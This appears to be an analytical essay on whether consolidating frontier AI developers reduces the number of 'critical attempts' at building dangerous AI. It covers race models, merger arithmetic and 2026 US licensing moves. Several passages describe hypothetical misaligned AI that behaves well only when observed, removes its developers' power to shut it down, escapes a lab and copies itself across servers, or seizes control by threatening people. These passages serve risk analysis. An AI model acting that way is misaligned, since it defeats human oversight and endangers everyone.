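# Consolidating frontier AI development to reduce the number of critical attempts

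## What consolidation means and why the number of attempts matters

Consolidation of frontier AI development means any reduction in the number of organisations that build the most capable AI systems, whether by law, by agreement or through the market. Governments could cause it with licences or a state project, and companies cause it, usually without meaning to, when they merge or drop out. It matters particularly to people who worry about AI catastrophe because each attempt to build a very powerful AI may carry some chance of an irreversible disaster. If so, ten attempts are probably riskier than two, though how much riskier depends on whether the attempts would fail for the same reasons.

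The disaster in question would come from misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well on the training tasks, rather than by writing its goals line by line. They cannot tell from a good score which goals produced it, because a model that shares their aims can look the same as one that only behaves well under observation.

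The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. A run of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can pay for that, so there are few frontier developers, meaning those able to train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their small number makes it conceivable to reduce it further.

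### The first critical try

Engineers can learn from most failures. When a bridge cracks, an inquiry finds the cause, and the next bridge is better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that at some point this will no longer be true of advanced AI. His "first critical try" is the first time people run an AI at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving no researchers to try again. Yudkowsky does not call alignment impossible, and expects that with unlimited retries researchers would find out within a century which ideas worked.

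A later essay, Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), makes the point with space probes. NASA engineers could repair the Viking 1 Mars lander by sending it software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another update, so they could not repair the mistake. A developer's power to shut down or retrain an AI is likewise a way to repair mistakes, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system would have a motive to take that power away.

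Yudkowsky accepts that developers will learn something by practising on weaker models first, but doubts that it will be enough. NASA could test the Mars Observer probe on the ground, had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but still lost it three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and collected over eleven months in zero gravity. The gap between test and reality is worse with AI, because a weak system that reasons well can tell that a bid for power would fail. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a strong system would behave, much as you learn little about how someone would handle a billion dollars by lending them ten. One commenter objected that this leaves open the main question of how much of what developers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. The objection seems right, because the probe stories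 show that repair channels fail and that test conditions differ from real ones, but not how likely a critical attempt at AI is to fail. The case for fewer attempts depends on that probability not being negligible.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's phrase more closely. Any act that would be fatal if an assumption behind it were false is a kind of critical try. Drinking bottled water is one, because it assumes that nobody has poisoned the bottle, but poisoning is so unlikely that no one worries. An irreversible failure is therefore cause for alarm only if it has a real chance of happening. People do sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where the stakes are low. Carlsmith also notes that even after a first success, somebody may build another system that is just as dangerous or more so. This last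 point matters most for consolidation, because the argument for fewer developers is mostly about later tries rather than the first one, which Yudkowsky's phrase emphasizes.

Carlsmith explains what makes a try critical using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it chose to. In the simplest case, one AI system has this ability without help from other AIs. In another, no single system has it, but a group would if its members coordinated, and people might have created that danger themselves by relying on some AIs to police others. Carlsmith also describes cases without coordination. For example, one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across servers in one country, a second does the same elsewhere without knowing of the first, and the combined effects of such escapes wear down human control. People may not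 cope if the escapes come days apart, but if they come six months apart, there is time to deal with one before the next. Carlsmith therefore treats failures close together in time as a separate problem from failures spread over a long period, and a harder one.

This difference affects how to count attempts. If one AI could take over alone, each developer that builds such a system makes an attempt, and closing a developer plausibly removes one. But if the danger comes from many systems combined, no single developer is responsible for the attempt, so closing one may change little. Consolidation could even move the world from the many-system case towards the single-system case. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same impersonal goals, so an economy that runs on a single developer's model might contain one very large agent in this sense. Carlsmith advises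 keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever win, which does not obviously favour having few developers.

A critical attempt is the building or deployment of an AI system powerful enough that, if it is misaligned, nobody can correct the failure afterwards. There may be no exact point at which AI becomes this powerful, because a takeover succeeds with some probability, and that probability may rise gradually from one system to the next.

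### Who could make an attempt in December 2026

Probably no existing model meets that definition. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's position with unusual access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This evidence covers one developer and one family of risks, and the models are now several months old. It suggests that critical attempts are still to come, perhaps soon, so the useful list is of organisations that could soon make one.

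*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a three-way race at the very front between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) ranks the same three ahead of xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which are also American companies with their own models.

China, by contrast, has dozens of developers by Gul's count, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. In November alone, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) released new models, according to *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), a monthly round-up by the state news agency Xinhua. New entrants include the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows how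 quickly a company outside the usual list can train a competitive model, though heavy use on a marketplace does not establish frontier capability.

On the research organisation Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months in 2026. Delays of this size postpone later attempts but do little to reduce their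 number. If an American company reaches the critical level and nothing else changes, several others could follow within about a year.

Public releases also understate what the leading companies have. Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but the version open to everyone has strong safeguards and the other is available only by application. The leading companies also have models that no customer has used. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their unreleased systems can do, though this is second-hand and worth little by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence of how little outsiders see. METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted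 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. A company could therefore make a critical attempt internally, months before a launch, and almost nobody outside would know.

### From thresholds to a single project

Proposals to reduce the number of frontier AI developers range from mild to drastic. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. If the duty is only to report a run or test the model, every developer who can afford to comply will continue, and the number of developers will fall slightly or not at all. A ban on training above the threshold is much harsher, because it stops every attempt that needs that much compute.

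Under a licensing system, developers need official approval before they train a model, or before they release one. The state then decides how many developers there are, and could approve ten or two. Which step needs the licence matters a great deal, because a licence required only for release leaves a company free to build a dangerous system and use it internally.

The extreme form of consolidation is a centralised project, which can be national, allied or global. In a national project, one organisation does all the frontier training in a country, and the government absorbs or closes the other developers. This does not consolidate developers in other countries. In the strictest form, an exclusive international project, several states run one joint developer and forbid frontier training anywhere else under their control. Only this form could reduce the number of frontier developers in the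 world to one, and only if every state able to host a rival joined.

Even the meaning of "centralised" is disputed. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress how unsure they are. AGI here means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A commenter objected that the essay missed the main argument for merging. In the commenter's view, each project draws from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, and one bad draw could be fatal because attack is easier than defence, so the world should draw as seldom as it can. When a defender of the essay pointed out that governments can regulate several projects without merging them, the commenter answered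 that rules strict enough to work would already amount to centralisation, because a central body would be deciding who may train which models, when and how.

The authors kept to the narrower meaning, in which "centralised" describes a world where only one project does pre-training, the long and expensive first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. By this definition, even strict rules on new training runs do not count as centralisation, because several organisations would still own powerful systems and could check one another.

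Both usages follow from what each side fears. Someone who fears a bad draw cares whether anybody can block a training run, and a licensing office can do that as well as a monopoly can. Someone who fears a coup cares who holds the finished system, and in that respect licensing four developers is very different from having a monopoly. The narrower usage is more helpful because it separates two policies with different dangers. Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single project applies less strongly to licensing, if at all, and the critic's urn argument supports controlling training, but not necessarily having one organisation do all of it.

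### Fewer developers, fewer attempts, slower progress

In debates about consolidation, people often conflate three aims: reducing the number of developers, reducing the number of critical attempts, and slowing progress. A policy can achieve any one of these without achieving the others.

A single developer makes many attempts if it trains a stronger model every few months, each beyond the critical level. Its teams may even race one another, as Forethought notes. By contrast, five developers under a strict licence might make one attempt between them in a decade. The critic with the urn wants developers to inspect each new system closely, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build the next only when confident that it will be safe, which is more demanding than a merger. A centralised project could work that way, but it could also skip these steps under pressure from a rival abroad.

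The number of attempts is also separate from the speed of development. Pooling the West's chips in one project could make its next model arrive sooner, though Hadshar and Davidson note that bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow it down. They add that a country that speeds up now may gain a large enough lead to slow down later, when AI first becomes dangerous, but they doubt this would work so well because China would probably speed up too. A pause, which some people propose as an alternative to consolidation, doesn't change the number of attempts if the same companies resume the same projects when it ends, though by then they may know more about making each attempt safe.

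## How the number of attempts changes the total risk

Suppose that every critical attempt has the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the result of another. Each attempt then goes well with probability 1 − p. The chances of independent events multiply, so n attempts all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

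1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 14% for three attempts, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. If the attempts share causes of failure and so tend to fail together, the total risk lies between 5% and the figure given for that number of attempts.

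The value of removing attempts depends on p. If p is 0.1%, ten attempts carry a total risk of only about 1%, so there is little to gain from having fewer. If p is 95%, even one attempt is probably fatal. Cutting five attempts to one then raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to 5%, and somebody that pessimistic should want no attempts at all. Cutting five attempts to one reduces the total risk most when p is about a third, from 87% to 33%. Consolidation is therefore most attractive to people who think an attempt is dangerous but more likely than not to succeed.

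### Merging developers without reducing attempts

The n in the formula counts attempts, and a merger reduces the number of companies. To see whether a merger helps, compare n separate attempts at risk p with a single project that makes m attempts at risk q each. The single project is safer only if

1 − (1 − q)^m < 1 − (1 − p)^n

The merger lowers the total risk if q, the risk per attempt after the merger, is below the break-even point of 1 − (1 − p)^(n/m). When the risks are small, this is nearly the same as requiring mq to be less than np.

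If five developers each make one attempt with a 5% risk, the total risk is 23%. Merging them does not reduce that total if the merged project trains five equally dangerous models with the same care. The table gives the break-even point for other numbers of attempts.

| Critical attempts by the merged project | Break-even risk per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% |
| 2 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
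| 20 | 1.3% |

A merged project that makes only one attempt could have four times the separate developers' risk per attempt and still leave the world safer, but one that makes twenty attempts must have about a quarter of their risk per attempt. Merging helps if the developers would otherwise have duplicated one another's work. For example, if five developers each train three models beyond the critical level, they make fifteen attempts, and the total risk is 54%. If a single project trained only three such models, the total risk would be 14%. But a merged project would also have all five companies' chips, and it may use them to train more often.

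It isn't obvious what counts as a separate attempt within one project. If a developer finds that a model is aligned and builds the next one by almost the same method, the second attempt is probably less risky than the first. At a constant risk of 5% per attempt, catastrophe becomes almost certain if the project continues for long enough. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each model, the total stays below 10% however many models the project trains. In the long run, the total risk depends more on how fast the risk per attempt falls than on the number of attempts. The risk per attempt could also rise, because each new model is more capable and the evidence from its predecessors may not carry over.

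In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with the capability gained. On this view, covering the same range of capability in ten small steps carries no more training risk than covering it in two large ones, though the simple formula would count ten attempts instead of two. A project that trains very rarely still carries risk, because its existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the total risk only if what safety researchers learn in the extra months outweighs the longer exposure to existing models.

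### Whether one failure is enough, or one success

Aaron Scher posted the urn argument under Hadshar and Davidson's essay. Scher separates the number of draws from the effect of racing, which leads developers to cut corners and so puts more misaligned AIs in the urn. Even if nobody raced, more projects would mean more draws, partly because nobody could halt them all.

Scher also distinguishes the argument from the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone and the most optimistic one goes ahead. The curse depends on differences of opinion, but in the urn argument the total risk grows with each attempt even if everyone agrees that each one has a 5% risk. Scher applies the same arithmetic to theft, which matters because a thief could then make a critical attempt too. In an example with invented numbers, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single project.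 With three projects, the thief would have to divide the effort and might have only a 33% chance against each, but would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

The argument is much weaker if attack is not easier than defence, because aligned AIs could then protect everyone from misaligned ones. Scher believes that if one side tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. Scher's reasons include that humans die easily, that assassins have killed 8% of US presidents in office, and that some new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour the attacker. Scher admits that killing everybody with current technology would be hard, but thinks an AI could gain control by threatening a small number of people. If Scher is right, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

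These examples make the premise plausible but don't prove it. An assassin has to succeed only once against one person, while a misaligned AI would have to overcome many defenders, some with AIs of their own. The total risk depends heavily on this premise. If the first aligned AI could reliably stop every later misaligned one, the total risk would stay at 5% however many attempts followed. Under Scher's premise, five attempts raise it to 23%.

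Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment, so it was not obvious to her that going from one project to two or three would be bad. She worried more about a misaligned AI that was the only powerful system than about one that existed alongside powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that a single responsible laboratory might make the whole field safer. It could find a way to align powerful AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that standard training methods make models seek power. It could also develop commercially viable safety practices, which would leave other companies without an excuse for not adopting them.

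Scher doubted that a company would hand such valuable knowledge to its competitors. Convincing evidence of danger might lead the government to stop the other companies, but Scher would call that centralisation. Of Davidson's three things, Scher thought a shared alignment method would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk if it happened, compared with 30% for the evidence and 20% for the safety practices.

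Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of solving it, and expected the five to offer better odds. Any given project has a 40% chance in both cases, but the first case certainly includes two aligned systems and three misaligned ones, while the second has a 60% chance that the only powerful system is misaligned. If Scher is right about attack and defence, the three misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in the first case, so the single project's 40% chance of survival is better. If two aligned systems can contain the other three, the first case is safe and relying on a single project adds an unnecessary 60% risk. The better option therefore depends on whether Scher's premise is true, which the comparison does not establish.

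The two sides were closer than this suggests. Davidson thought that for the next few years the benefit of having one good project among several would far outweigh the risk of having a bad one, but that this could easily reverse once AI was powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world. Most critical attempts, as defined here, belong to that later period. Later in the same thread, Davidson had become more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six, which supports some consolidation but not a monopoly.

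### How rivalry raises the risk of each attempt

So far p has been independent of n, but in practice it probably rises with n, because a developer with more rivals has more reason to cut corners. The standard model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

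A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the added risk of disaster in those cases gives it an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. When µ/(en) is less than 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number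 of teams.

With µ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With three teams it is 33%, and with five it is 60%. Only the winner builds an AI in this model, so there is always one attempt, and the whole increase comes from p, the risk per attempt. If the four losers also finished their AIs with as little care, there would be five attempts at 60% each, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99%. Having fewer developers can therefore reduce both the rivalry that raises p and the number of attempts, and these effects compound.

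Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but the benefit depends on what the teams know. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the same µ and e give a risk of 56% with two teams and 72% with five, so going from five teams to two removes 16 percentage points of risk instead of 60. This version is probably closer to the present, since AI companies constantly test their own models. In this version, merging can also increase the risk. When skill matters much more than cutting corners (µ at 5), the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

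In most newer models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), in an account from the authors' side, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The paper finds only that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances.

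Gan estimates this effect for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. This baseline assumes that adding a lab doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given pace of research, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. The total risk still rises with each lab from one to five when Gan instead gives every lab its own fixed danger, so that more labs also mean more chances of catastrophe. The direction of the effect is more informative than the sizes of these numbers, which mean little because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the strength of the competition to fit an assumed pace of research.

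In Gan's model, a common rule limiting the pace of research at all three labs lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, while going from three labs to two lowers it only to 53%. Setting the number of labs to one in Gan's equations gives the same slow pace as the common rule, so a monopoly would lower the risk by the same amount as the rule. The rule leaves almost no computing power for making models more capable, and under it the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could make either the rule or a monopoly much harder to maintain.

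Competition can lead developers to wait rather than rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that two firms may both hold back, each hoping to learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. But the paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Nobody can do that after a failed critical attempt, so this reason to wait is weakest for those attempts.

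Firms may also slow down because they fear a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research catches up at a steady rate. The firms can settle into a pattern where the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, though hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Real companies do hide capabilities, so they may race for longer than the danger would justify if everyone could see it.

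### Amodei's objection to the dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says it is wrong to see AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster on each roll. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He also believes that a responsible company can make its rivals safer by publishing its methods and by attracting staff they would like to hire. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and wants legislation to support it.

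The objection is right that lowering p, the risk per attempt, also lowers the total risk. Ten attempts at 0.5% carry a total risk of 4.9%, slightly less than a single attempt at 5%, so cutting the risk of each attempt tenfold helps about as much as removing nine attempts out of ten. But the argument for fewer attempts does not depend on a fixed p. If each attempt has its own risk, the chance that all go well is the product of their separate chances of going well, and every attempt with any risk lowers it. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero.

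A careful company's effect on its rivals matters much more than its own risk. Suppose five developers each make one attempt at 5% risk, and a sixth joins them with a risk of only 0.5%. If the other five carry on as before, the total rises from 22.6% to 23.0%. The newcomer offsets this increase if its example lowers each rival's risk by just a tenth of a percentage point, to 4.9%. If its presence instead makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk by a similar amount, it increases the total through both its own attempt and theirs. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

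The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. This objection seems fair. It is hard to dispute that care can change p, but the question is how low care can bring p for a system more capable than its makers.

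Gan's model gives a rough test of how far one company's good behaviour spreads. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. This case tests restraint on speed, whereas Amodei relies mainly on safer methods spreading. But Gan also tries a case in which all three labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%. The risk then falls to 54%, and it would fall further if the labs did not respond to the extra safety by racing harder.

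## Licensing who may train or release frontier models

A company can normally train and sell an AI model unless somebody shows that it has broken a rule. Under licensing, the developer must first persuade an official that its plans are safe enough, and must wait while the official is unsure. This suits critical attempts better than fines, which can only be imposed after a failure.

Licensing once had support from people it would regulate. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company favoured licensing requirements based on risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime.

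### The 2023 design

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how licences might work. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper covers general-purpose models that could be capable enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The definition says "could" because any duty on developers has to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper suggests a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models, but concedes that its definition is too vague to put into law.

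To release a model, the developer would have to show that it met safety standards. It would assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it, and let outside experts test it. The results would determine how widely the developer could release the model, and it would have to watch for new dangers afterwards. To train a model, the developer would have to show that it could protect the model from thieves, kept a register of safety incidents, and had assessed the risks before starting the run. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a standard against large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

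They do not say which agency should decide. That agency would need powers to demand information, visit sites and order audits, and enough in-house experts to avoid depending on the companies. One existing scheme they cite is the US programme for dangerous pathogens, which requires laboratories to register with the government, carry out security assessments and admit inspectors.

A developer would keep its licence only while it met the standards. Anderljung and colleagues point to financial regulators, who can revoke a bank's licence. A bank that loses its licence has to stop taking deposits, but a developer would still have the trained model on its servers, so the regulator would also need power over what the developer does with that model.

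Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest systems, and warned that requiring them for 2023's models might burden developers more than the danger warranted. Models have become far more capable since, so this concern is weaker now.

### Permission to train and permission to release

A release licence would work much like drug approval, which lets a company develop a medicine but not sell it until it has passed its tests. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI. Thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally while still testing them, and a company may build a model solely to produce inventions to sell.

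This gap matters most for critical attempts, because a model able to take over could start from its developer's own computers, without being released to customers.

A training licence can prevent a critical attempt, but the regulator has to decide before there is a model to examine. It can look at the developer's security, its earlier models and its forecast of what the new one will do. The regulator can learn little from this evidence about whether the new model will be aligned, since earlier models may have behaved well only because they were weak. Approving a run in stages would help somewhat. Training can take months and developers usually save copies of the model along the way, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest compulsory tests of those copies. A regulator could make permission to continue depend on the results, though the tests would probably detect dangerous abilities more reliably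 than bad goals.

### How the United States came to approve models in 2026

The United States acquired something close to a release licence in the summer of 2026, without a law from Congress. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials use a classified test to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

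Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. But the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, and that without one the courts would have stopped it at once.

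Ten days later, in a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export statute to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that applying the same standard to every company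 would halt essentially all new releases.

Commerce often sends private letters like this, but they usually concern particular buyers of chips or chip-making equipment in China. This one covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. The firm also reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

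On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials can still make an effective threat with a doubtful legal power if they can impose restrictions in an afternoon and withdraw them before a court rules.

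Apparently with this in mind, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government had approved a general launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report that the think tank Center for American Progress cites in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

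The Center accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together let the president set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release its model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view from the executive order alone, and treated the events of June as confirmation. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from the delay to GPT-5.6 that Anthropic's case was not a one-off.

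The description seems right for release, since OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait but had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. It does not fit training. The letter to Anthropic restricted work inside the company by keeping foreign employees away from the models for two weeks, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

This arrangement also lacks the published rules of the 2023 design. The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October, so it was unclear even which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. In the most recent step, on 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding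 accord (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

The order is triggered by a model's skill at hacking. Someone worried about misalignment would choose a different trigger first, but this one may cover some of the same models, because a model able to escape its developer's control would probably be good at hacking.

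### Disclosure laws, China's approvals and emergency powers

California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose information, but not to get approval before training a model. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the state then passed the much narrower SB 53. Under this law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and officials get the means to check that evidence. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see this as a way to gather evidence for later policy without committing to rules that may not work. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and all three are based on published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as the main difference between its law and the other two.

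China does require approval, but only for release. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, says the country's registration process has become a licence that gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. Like any release licence, this does not restrict developers' internal attempts.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office for the FRONTIER Act, and on Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, for Anthropic's draft.

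| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Harm at stake | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| How close the danger must be | Imminent | Foreseeable and imminent |
| What the government can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |
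| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with Commerce, without a licence |

Neither bill would license developers. A company could train and release models until somebody found an imminent danger, so the burden of proof would stay with the government. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check the largest developers, and the bill's text (2026) states the grounds for withdrawing a licence more exactly than Anderljung and colleagues did for developers. An evaluator would lose its licence if the models it had verified proved too risky, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

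Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as the weaker of the two. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

The FRONTIER Act has safeguards for developers whose models are restricted. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe in any other way. Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, after a single letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. The Act would provide most of what Anthropic asked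 for in June, a fair and transparent process in statute, without making officials wait for a judge while the danger grows.

Both powers would probably come too late for a critical attempt. Both bills require evidence of imminent danger, and there would be none if a misaligned model behaved well in tests. A regulator that licenses training can refuse a licence because it is unsure whether the model would be safe.

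### Whether licensing reduces the number of developers

As far as outsiders know, none of these measures has removed a frontier developer. Dozens of developers operate under China's approval rules. In the United States, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 reached the general public about 12 days late. A much longer delay could reduce the number of attempts indirectly, because a company that cannot sell its current model may be unable to pay for the next one.

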